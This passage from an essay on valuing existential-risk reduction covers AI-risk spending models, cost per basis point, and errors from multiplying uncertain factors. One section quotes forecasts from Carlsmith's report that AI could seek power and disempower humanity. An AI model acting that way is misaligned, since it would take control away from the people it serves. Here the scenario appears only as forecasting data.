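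Those figures are the value of removing the risk completely. To find out how much to spend, Jones also needs to know what the money achieves. In the model, a society faces a one-time risk of extinction from AI. It can spend part of its income on lowering the risk, and it consumes the rest. It should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good as it would have done as consumption. This gives the condition:

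s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × L

- s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk.
- η (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ (delta) is the size of the risk.
- L is the value of people's future lives, measured in years of their current consumption.

If total spending is x, one more dollar lowers risk by η × δ ÷ x. This is v, written as total risk (δ) times the share of it that the dollar removes (η ÷ x). Jones's condition therefore compares the quantity that the earlier models estimate with the value of staying alive.

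For a cautious answer, Jones sets η at 0.01, δ at 1% and L at 180:

s ÷ (1 − s) = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

So s is also about 1.8%. This places no value on future generations.

The three inputs are not equally well supported. The 180 corresponds to the usual $10 million per life, which economists have studied for decades. The 1% is well below the 5% median that Jones cites from a survey of experts. No data supports the 0.01. It seems pessimistic, since it means doubling all spending would remove only about 0.7% of the risk, just below the range Kwa thought plausible for most problems. But if nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, and more spending wouldn't help them find out, the true value could be zero.

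Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The central case assumes that half the risk can't be removed at any price and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest.

| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP | Simulations where the best share is zero | Simulations where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, only present people count | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
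| Risk of 0–2%, a future population of the same size also counts | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Risk of 0–10%, only present people count | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

In a third of the first set, society should spend nothing. This is consistent with the cautious answer of 1.8%, because η depends on how much society already spends. When a society spends almost nothing, raising its spending by 1% adds almost no money, so η is close to zero. Someone who assumes η is at least 0.01 has already assumed that some substantial level of spending is worthwhile. In the central case, the first dollar returns about three times its cost. If any one of the risk, the share of it that money can remove, or the effectiveness of spending were a fifth as large, the first dollar wouldn't be worth spending.

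The 8.1% is the average of the answers people would give if they knew the inputs, and the best share for someone who doesn't know them could be different. Jones concludes more modestly that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion.

Governments don't seem to follow this rule for other extinction risks. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, checked it against asteroid defence. On rough assumptions, the United States spent about $3 billion and halved a ten-year risk of 2.4 in 100,000. That saves around 4,000 American lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each, compared with the benchmark of $7.5 million in Jones's paper. Chevalier's figure counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as killing the whole population. Leaving those asteroids out raises the cost per life to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark.

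Chevalier suggests several reasons why spending is so low. People may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may not think of extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. Each country also pays the full cost of its programme but gets only part of the benefit. This could be a bigger problem with AI, because if one country slows down to be safe, others may speed up to take its place. Jones's percentages are what a society should spend if it could act as a single person. They don't measure how much risk a donor's next $10 million will remove.

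### Twelve scenarios

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, took the opposite approach in 2023: she assumed various amounts of risk reduction per dollar and compared the results with charities that help people and animals now. Duffy counted only the people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, to see whether existential risk work can compete without relying on benefits in the distant future.

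Each scenario describes a $100 million project that may lower the risk, do nothing or raise it. The table converts the risk reductions to basis points per $1 billion. The last column gives healthy life-years per $1,000.

| Scenario | Chance it lowers / raises the risk | Basis points removed if it works | Expected basis points | Life-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% / 9% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
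| 2 | 11% / 9% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 50% / 41% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 81% / 9% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 50% / 41% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 81% / 9% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 81% / 9% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 50% / 41% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 11% / 9% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 81% / 9% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 81% / 9% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 11% / 9% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

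Duffy considers the last three implausible, because they remove far more risk per dollar than even optimistic researchers expect.

On the same scale, malaria nets score 19 life-years per $1,000. Scenario 1 does slightly worse than nets, and scenarios 6 to 9 do about 20 to 45 times better. A population of about 8 billion over 150 years amounts to 1.2 trillion life-years, so reducing the risk by one basis point is worth 120 million life-years. Nets would produce the same benefit for $6.3 billion, so existential risk work has to cost less than that per basis point to beat them.

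Campaigns that get hens out of cages are harder to beat. They score 1,132 with Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer or flourish compared with humans, and 73 with much lower estimates. The higher score corresponds to a price of $106 million per basis point, and none of the nine scenarios that Duffy finds possible is that cheap. A hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms scores 1,471 or 18.5, depending on a similar judgement about shrimp. The choice between people and animals can therefore matter more than any differences between scenarios 4 and 9.

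The results also depend on how averse the donor is to causing harm. Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but scenario 9 has only an 11% chance of helping and is almost as likely to make things worse. In one of Duffy's models, the donor still gives credit for small changes in probability but puts extra weight on the worst changes a project might cause. With the stronger version of this aversion, scenario 7 still scores about 630, while scenario 9 falls to about −400, which is worse than doing nothing.

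Duffy's range for risk reduction per $1 billion comes from what researchers in the field consider plausible, and the model calculates the consequences. The results are therefore not evidence that work on existential risk removes 1 or 7 basis points per $1 billion. Some of the assumptions are also generous. Every scenario is positive in expectation, and a project that backfires never does more harm than the good it would have done by succeeding.

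Rethink Priorities has also built a general tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which lets users enter their own inputs as ranges. It draws 150,000 random combinations from those ranges and reports the spread of results. By default, it counts only the next thousand years. With a longer time limit, the average value of existential risk work switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of draws. Almost all of the value came from rare cases in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads quickly through space.

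That instability comes mainly from W, which cancels when someone is choosing between two existential risks. But the possibility of backfiring doesn't cancel, because a project that raises the risk is bad no matter how large the future is.

### What a basis point is worth and what one costs

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, written some years before it appeared in 2026, collects many of the prices that people have put on a basis point. The prices range from a few million dollars to more than $70 billion.

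| Basis of the figure | Price per basis point | What the price means |
|---|---|---|
| The field spends all its money and ends all the risk | $4.2 million (median) | Buy eagerly below this |
| Technical AI safety research so far | $27 million (median) | What a basis point may cost |
| One contributor's gut feeling about available grants | $100 million to $1 billion | What a funder might pay |
| A worldwide project takes existential risk from 100% to zero | $3.2 billion (median) | Never buy above this |
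| Saving the people alive today at charity prices | $3.5 billion | What a basis point is worth |
| Open Philanthropy's estimate of $200 trillion per world saved | $20 billion | What a basis point is worth |
| The author's own earlier answer | Over $70 billion | What a basis point is worth |

Only the first four rows help a funder who has already chosen existential risk over global health.

The first estimate, whose mean is the $5.4 million given earlier, comes from dividing $3–15 billion of available money by a total risk of 7% to 30%. The $3.2 billion is based on an imagined project employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years. If a proposal costs more than that per basis point, even all of humanity couldn't solve the problem that way. The asteroid search fails this test by a factor of about 60,000 on Newberry's numbers for large asteroids. The search may still have been a good purchase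 because of the smaller ones.

The AI safety row is the only one that estimates the cost of existing work. It assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in the field for an average of three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and that together they have removed between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk. The author chose 0.01% because it seemed too low and 2% because it seemed a reasonable upper limit.

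The median cost of AI safety research is $27 million per basis point of risk removed, but the mean is $94 billion. The mean is so high because in a few simulations the field has achieved almost nothing, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. For someone with a fixed budget, it makes more sense to average the risk removed per dollar. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* gives this as 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. The same simulation can therefore make AI safety research look very cheap or very expensive, depending on whether one averages basis points per dollar or dollars per basis point. All three figures describe the field's average cost, and with logarithmic returns the next basis point would cost more.

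One conversion in the same analysis is wrong. It reports that the default settings of the cross-cause model give a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8–20 billion, "or 1 basis point for $1.6M to $4M". But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133–333 million per basis point, about 83 times the reported figure.

Even this price may be too low. Rethink Priorities says the model measures effectiveness by the proportional reduction in yearly risk. If the 0.6% is a relative reduction and the total risk is 10%, the project removes only 6 basis points, at $1.3–3.3 billion each. A funder using the table should be eager to fund the project at the mistaken price. At $133–333 million per basis point, AI safety research looks several times cheaper than the project, and at $3.3 billion the project is too expensive to consider.

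Mistakes in p can be just as large. In April 2026, a student published a calculation of the value of a career in AI safety, using deliberately cautious inputs. The student estimated that a new researcher does as much good as someone giving about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. This assumed a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which the student credited to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate had been 25%. The result is roughly proportional to this number, so the correction would make the career look about 33 times more valuable. The correction happens to strengthen the student's case, but an error in the other direction would have meant that the career was overvalued.

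## What goes wrong when separately estimated factors are multiplied?

In models like those in the last section, the chance of a catastrophe may come from a survey, the total amount of work from a spending forecast, and the effect of a grant from somebody's guess. Even if every input is a fair average, the product can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### When p and m depend on each other

Suppose a risk is either likely and hard to prevent or unlikely and easy to prevent, and we think these two worlds are equally probable:

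| World | p | m | p × m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, hard to prevent | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Unlikely, easy to prevent | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.0505 | 0.00125 |

Multiplying the average chance that the problem arises (p) by the average marginal chance of solving it (m) gives 0.013, but the true expected value is 0.00125, about a tenth of that. The product is too high because nearly all of the average m comes from the world where the problem hardly ever arises, and the work is rarely needed there.

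Writing E for expected value, the general rule is:

E(p × m) = E(p) × E(m) + covariance of p and m

The covariance is positive if p and m tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Here it is about −0.012.

The error disappears if we estimate m given that humanity faces the problem. Learning that the problem had arisen would raise the probability of the first world from 50% to 0.5 ÷ 0.52 = 96.2%. The right m is then 0.962 × 0.001 + 0.038 × 0.1 = 0.0048, and the product is 0.26 × 0.0048 = 0.00125.

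Cotton-Barratt defined m's main input as the resources a problem will receive "in the worlds where" people have to face it. But people who are asked how much another $10 million would help will probably picture the world they expect, and the problem may never come up in that world. In *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, St Jules (2020) notes that people comparing causes generally ignore such correlations between factors.

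The dependence between p and m can go in either direction. A risk may be likely because it is hard to prevent. For example, if a dangerous virus is easy to make, someone is more likely to make it, and a grant to restrict the ingredients achieves less. Evidence that a problem is coming also attracts other funders, which lowers m. In these cases, multiplying the averages overstates the value of the work. But if a technology is advancing quickly, humanity is more likely to face the problem it creates and will have done less work on it by then, so p and m are both high. Multiplying the averages then understates the value.

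St Jules shows that the error can be arbitrarily large in general, but that a bound on either factor limits it. If p is certain to be between 0.2 and 0.6, the true value is between 0.2 and 0.6 times the average m. If the average p is 0.4, multiplying the averages overstates the true value by at most a factor of 2 and understates it by at most a factor of 1.5. Since p can't exceed 1, the understatement is never more than a factor of 1 divided by the average p. The overstatement can be far larger, because p can be close to zero.

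Factors can also depend on each other through how someone defines the problem. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to back-of-the-envelope estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, gives the example of a campaign to vaccinate 100 people. Suppose the campaign expands its problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom it can hardly reach. Importance rises about 1,000-fold and neglectedness barely changes. An estimator who relies on Kwa's rule of thumb will lower tractability by at most 100-fold, so the campaign looks ten times better, even though the money still goes to the same 100 people.

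### Dividing by an uncertain total

Under logarithmic returns, m is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work by the deadline. Suppose x is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 researcher-years. The average is 505, and 1 ÷ 505 is about 0.002. But the expected value of 1/x is (0.1 + 0.001) ÷ 2 = 0.0505, about 25 times as high. Extra work does most of its good in the case where few other people work on the problem, and averaging x first gives that case almost no weight. Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted the comparison of early and later AI to use the expected value of 1/x.

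Averaging x before taking its inverse makes m too low unless x is certain. Suppose our uncertainty about x is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If there is about a two-thirds chance that x is within a factor of 3 of its median, the expected value of 1/x is 3.3 times the inverse of the average of x. If there is the same chance that x is within a factor of 10, it is about 200 times the inverse of the average.

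We shouldn't take that 200 literally, because it comes mostly from worlds where x is too small for logarithmic returns to hold.

Averaging cost per life causes a similar problem. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, or one per $100. But the average of the cost per life in the three cases is about $3,400, because a life costs $10,000 in the first case. For the same reason, the simulation of AI safety research in the last section could give a cost per basis point of either $7.4 million or $94 billion. Correcting the mistake of averaging cost per life changed one published estimate, for grants to criminal justice reform, by a factor of ten, and two others by less than a factor of two.

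The right method is less obvious when the cost is uncertain. Suppose a project is certain to save one life and costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990 with equal probability. A donor who funds it once, whatever it costs, pays $1,000 per life on average. A donor who has $6,000 and can repeat the project saves 600, 6 or about 3 lives. The average is 203 lives, or about $30 per life. The essay originally recommended the $1,000 figure but switched to lives saved per dollar after readers pointed out that donors usually have a fixed amount to give.

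Health economists settled on a similar rule decades ago. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty*, recommended dividing the average cost by the average effect, and warned that averaging the cost-effectiveness ratios can lead to inefficient choices. With a fixed budget, dividing the averages gives the same answer as averaging lives per dollar.

### Comparing two options

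Cotton-Barratt's warning to take expectations before dividing matters even when one option is clearly better. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and grants to A and B reduce existential risk by these amounts, in millionths:

| World | A | B | A ÷ B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem is hard | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Problem is easy | 100 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 50.5 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 2.75 |

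Grant A is the better choice, by 50.5 to 27.5. The average of A ÷ B makes the two look almost equal, and the average of B ÷ A makes B look nearly three times as good. Both averages give the hard world half the weight, though neither grant achieves much there.

Ratios are still useful when the same unknown fact affects both options, as in Cotton-Barratt's example of cutting carbon emissions and helping communities adapt to climate change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dollar spent on cutting emissions does 1 unit of good if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe, and that a dollar spent on adaptation does half as much in each case. Cutting emissions then does twice as much good per dollar however severe the warming is. Similarly, if two projects address the same risk, p cancels out of the ratio, so people who disagree about p can still agree on which project to fund.

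A simulation keeps this advantage only if it uses the same draw of warming severity for both options. If it draws severity separately for each one, the ratio will range from 0.02 to 200.

### A single best guess for each factor

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. People who enter one best guess for each factor often get a large number, and then can't explain why we haven't detected anyone, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

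Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses about each factor as certain. In their toy model, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of 1 in a billion. With 100 billion stars, that means 100 expected civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of an empty galaxy. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the whole product tiny.

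The *average* number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the factors are independent and each has a mean of 0.1. The single guesses give the wrong chance of an empty galaxy because that chance depends on the whole distribution. Wider ranges increase the gap between the average and the typical case. With ranges that Sandberg and colleagues thought reflected current science, the mean number of civilisations is 27 million but the median is 0.32.

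The value of extra work, v, is an average, so single guesses for p and m are fine if they are means and the factors are independent. But a "best guess" is often closer to a median, which can be far too low. For example, someone who gives equal credence to a 1% risk and a 31% risk should use the mean, 16%, rather than the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 5.6%.

Logarithmic scores like 80,000 Hours' encourage this mistake, because people naturally average the points. In an example from St Jules, a quantity has a 10% chance of being 1 billion and a 90% chance of being 1 million. Its expected value is about 101 million, but averaging the logarithms gives 2 million. The difference is 3.4 points on 80,000 Hours' scale (St Jules puts it at about 2), which is enough to reorder many causes.

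### Long chains of steps

Some models multiply many probabilities, one for each step on the way to a catastrophe. Each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people estimate these conditional probabilities so badly that they should avoid the method.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

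Multiplying the chances of passing each stage can give far too low a result when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. Suppose a candidate in a six-stage contest is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the contest, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The true chance of passing all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 27%. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, so the chance of passing the other two is 81%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver's low starting probability may have been reasonable, and criticises only his use of 50% for each remaining stage after four successes.

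Yudkowsky describes two other errors. People may treat a step as necessary when there are other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so adding steps can make anything look unlikely. If ten steps should each be assigned 95%, the overall chance is 60%, but someone who cautiously assigns 80% to each gets 11%.

Multiplying factors can also make catastrophe look too likely. If *survival* requires six steps with a 50% chance each, catastrophe looks 98% likely. In *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, discussants thought that a well-known chain of steps to an AI catastrophe was biased towards optimism, but that a chain of steps to survival would just be biased towards pessimism instead.

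Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probability for each step was already conditional on the earlier steps. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, and hard to update far enough. But he pointed out that businesses routinely multiply probabilities this way to predict how many people will become customers, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure directly.

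Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI that seeks power against its designers' wishes used a chain of six steps. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compared the report's numbers with superforecasters' medians:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of AI is feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
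| Aligning it is hard | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the steps | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall figure is five times the product of their medians. This could be the multiple-stage fallacy, but medians taken from different people need not multiply to the group's median answer. The superforecasters also put a 40% chance on artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance on an existential catastrophe from it by 2200. Multiplying along this shorter chain gives 2.4%, which is higher than their overall figure but covers a longer period.

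In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith responded to the worry by saying that *not* breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. The report included a version with fewer steps as a check. The superforecasters' survey also asked whether the product of their estimates differed from the probability they would have given directly. A large difference means that at least one of a forecaster's numbers needs another look, but it doesn't show which.

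### Calculating whole scenarios

The way to avoid most of these errors is to calculate v separately in each complete scenario and average at the end. Suppose a technology is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If it advances quickly, p is 0.8 and people will have spent $100 million on safety by the deadline. If it advances slowly, p is 0.2 and they will have spent $10 billion. The difficulty could be anywhere from $20 million to $20 billion. Here are three ways to estimate the value of a $1 million grant:

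| Method | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| Average p and x separately, then calculate | 0.14 basis points |
| Average p and m separately, then multiply | 3.7 basis points |
| Calculate p × m in each scenario, then average | 5.8 basis points |

Only the last is right, and the first is too low by a factor of 40. A simulation repeats the calculation for thousands of scenarios, which helps with any model that isn't a simple sum. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model* (Thom, 2022) explains that running a standard type of health model on average inputs doesn't give the average result.

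A simulation that draws every input independently repeats the error of treating related inputs as unrelated thousands of times. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* (Jackson and colleagues, 2010) says that health economists often ignore correlations because they are hard to specify. It proposes fitting the whole model to data at once, which estimates the correlations along with everything else. Even medical researchers sometimes lack the data to do this. *Association between a regional reimbursement policy and treatment escalation*, a 2026 study of treatments for high blood pressure in the lungs, had no data on how the effects of different drugs were correlated, so it avoided drawing those effects independently, which might have misrepresented the uncertainty.

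For existential risks, people have to use judgement to estimate the correlations between factors. They also have to decide which scenarios to include, and taking more random draws won't add a scenario they left out. Even Sandberg and colleagues treated their factors as uncorrelated in the main analysis, though they tested two ways the factors might be linked and found only modest effects.

*ITN 201* recommends asking which worldviews would push several inputs in the same direction, rather than varying each input at random. For instance, someone who expects fast AI progress should change p, x and the relevance of present work together. The guide also suggests making a second estimate by a completely different method. As an easier first step, St Jules proposes treating the inputs as independent, then using their ranges to see how much dependence could change the answer. If dependence couldn't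 change which cause ranks highest, there is no need to model it.

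## How do other risks change the value of reducing one?

The formula v = p × m measures how much work lowers the risk from one source. But if humanity avoids that catastrophe and then suffers a different one, the work has achieved little. The value of reducing one risk therefore depends on the other risks humanity faces, now and in later centuries.

### Several risks in one period

Suppose humanity faces several independent risks this century, with chances of catastrophe q1, q2, q3 and so on. People get through the century only if they survive all of them:

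chance of survival = (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × (1 − q3) × …

A small cut in q1 raises the chance of survival by the size of the cut times the chance of surviving everything else. With only two risks, of 30% and 10%, the chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Taking 1 percentage point off the 30% risk raises it by 0.9 points, but taking 1 point off the 10% risk raises it by 0.7 points, because the 30% risk is more likely than the 10% risk to make the effort pointless.

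A comparison between work on risks A and B therefore needs one more factor:

value of work on A ÷ value of work on B = [v(A) ÷ v(B)] × [(1 − q(B)) ÷ (1 − q(A))]

Any third risk affects both options equally and cancels.

The extra factor can be large when survival is unlikely. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. The chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% doubles this to 3.2%, but raising the 4% to 9% brings it to 3.6%. The 5-point improvement helps more than the 40-point one because it increases the chance of surviving that risk by a larger proportion.

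Toby Ord covers this effect in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, and also notes that it makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero. Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, and suggests checking how much a conclusion changes if they are independent, fully correlated or fully anti-correlated. Here is that check for a 10% risk and a 20% risk:

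| How the two risks are related | Total risk | Fall from ending the 10% risk | Fall from ending the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
| The smaller catastrophe happens only if the larger one does | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |
| They never happen together | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |

In the middle row, ending the smaller risk achieves nothing, because whenever that catastrophe would happen, the other one happens too. A less extreme version of this is plausible if both risks come mainly from the same source, such as a war between great powers.

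### How people divide a budget

Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget among independent risks. Each risk has a current chance of survival, s, and an *addressability*, a, which is how much s would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. Half the budget would raise s by half as much.

The next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a. Spending on that risk raises s, so the ratio rises too. Once it equals the next-lowest ratio, the money should go to both risks in amounts that keep their ratios equal. Risks whose ratios are still higher when the money runs out get nothing.

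For example, with invented numbers:

| Risk | Chance of survival now (s) | Rise if it gets the whole budget (a) | s ÷ a | Best share of budget | Chance of survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50 points | 0.2 | 70% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 50 points | 0.6 | 30% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 | 0% | 60% |

This division raises the chance of surviving all three from 1.8% to 12.2%. An even split would raise it to only 8.7%. Money has the same effect on the chance of surviving A as on the chance of surviving B, but A should get more than twice as much because people are less likely to survive it.

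Elga and colleagues ran two experiments to see how people handle such problems, with a total of 2,072 American participants, not counting those who failed an attention check. Participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, with the goal of minimising the chance that any of the three disasters happened. In the first experiment, 783 people each solved 6 problems from a set of 120.

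Participants spread the money too evenly. One measure of spread is entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get equal shares. The participants' allocations averaged 1.03, and the best allocations averaged 0.83. Participants gave more to risks that money could reduce more easily, but too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. When the researchers fitted a simple rule to the answers, its weight on the chance of survival was 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the best allocations. The weights on how easily money could reduce a risk were much closer, at 2.39 for participants and 2.98 for the best allocations.

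The second experiment tested whether clearer wording would help. One group of 797 people saw how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of it happening. Another group of 492 also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, so most of the arithmetic was already done. Neither group did better. Of the people recruited for the second group, 59% weren't included in the sample, compared with about 34% for the first.

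Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers a few complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so they don't have to combine the risks in their heads. They also want the experiments repeated with policymakers. They acknowledge that the problems in these experiments unrealistically assume each dollar helps as much as the last. With diminishing returns, the best allocation is usually more even, so spreading money too widely would do less harm.

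In an online discussion of the study, Vasco Grilo objected that its probabilities were far from realistic. In one of its problems, the chances of disaster were 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. If every risk is below about 10%, the chance of surviving any one of them is close to 1, and adding up the reductions gives nearly the right answer. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small cut in the first is worth 10% more than an equal cut in the second. If the chance of surviving the first is 80%, the cut in the first is worth 24% more.

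Grilo's objection seems right for most comparisons. Even for someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, reducing that risk by one basis point is worth only about twice as much as reducing a very small risk by the same amount. By comparison, the two groups in the nuclear survey disagreed by a factor of ten about what a single grant would achieve.

People also seem to misjudge smaller risks when they face them repeatedly. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds of a game, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction". If they went extinct, they lost their whole bonus and any chance to earn more, but they could pay a small amount to halve that round's risk. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have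 with the best strategy. Even at 2.5% a round, someone who never paid would have only an 8% chance of lasting all 100.

### Catastrophes that people survive

Other risks can also make it *more* valuable to prevent a catastrophe, if the catastrophes leave survivors. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, studied disasters that destroy part of the economy and concluded that governments can't evaluate them one at a time.

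In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a known future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Welfare in each period is −1 ÷ consumption, so losing a dollar hurts more when people are poorer.

If only one catastrophe existed, society would give up at most 33% of its consumption to prevent it. With the second one also coming, it would give up 40%, since people will be poorer in future and will miss the lost consumption more. The benefit of preventing either catastrophe is therefore greater than its cost of 35%. But society should prevent only one:

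| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

After paying to prevent the first catastrophe, society is poorer now and safer later, so it would give up only 33% of what it has left to prevent the second. Martin and Pindyck also show that dealing with the worst catastrophe first can be a mistake. In an example with three catastrophes, preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, and society should choose it if it could prevent only one. Without that limit, the best plan is to prevent the other two and accept the first.

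Background risk, meaning the risk from all other sources, raises the value of reducing a particular risk when the other catastrophes would be partial, because they would leave people poorer and make what they still have matter more to them. It lowers that value when the other catastrophes would cause extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from the reduction.

These results matter most for governments considering programmes that cost a noticeable share of national income, like the ones in Jones's model of AI risk. Martin and Pindyck find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works for a few projects that are small relative to the economy. A donor deciding where to give $10 million can therefore ignore the grant's effect on society's wealth, but can't ignore the other catastrophes.

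### The biosecurity model

Risks in later centuries can have a much larger effect on the estimates. The best-known example is the model of biological extinction risk by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They calculated:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

- C is the cost of the work, $250 billion.
- N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes expected in a century.
- L is the number of life-years lost in one, about 10^16. This comes from 10 billion people living on Earth for at least a million years.
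- R is the share of the risk that the work removes, 1%.

The money would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank estimated that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a disease to defeat medical defences.

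They estimated N in three ways. One was the 2008 Oxford survey, which gave 2% for engineered pandemics and 0.05% for natural ones.

Another estimate covers research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A risk assessment put the chance of a global pandemic from a laboratory accident in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that only a quarter of the research happens in the United States. If such a pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the risk is between 1.6 and 80 in a million per century.

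They based the remaining estimate on the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which follow a power law. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Extending this pattern to 5 billion deaths gives each attack about a 1 in 70,000 chance of being that deadly. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that one this deadly would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 140 in a million per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 50 in a million.

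With these inputs, saving a life-year costs between 12.5 cents and $1,600. If the same money went to preventing ordinary biological attacks, which kill up to tens of people, each life-year would cost at least $25 million. But the extinction estimates are all based on 10^16 life-years following if humanity avoids this one kind of catastrophe, and they leave out everything else that could cut the future short.

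### Adding the risks of later centuries

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, added the missing risks. In the revised model, humanity faces a total existential risk of r in every century, of which b is biological. Each century that people survive contains 10^12 life-years. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected number of future life-years is:

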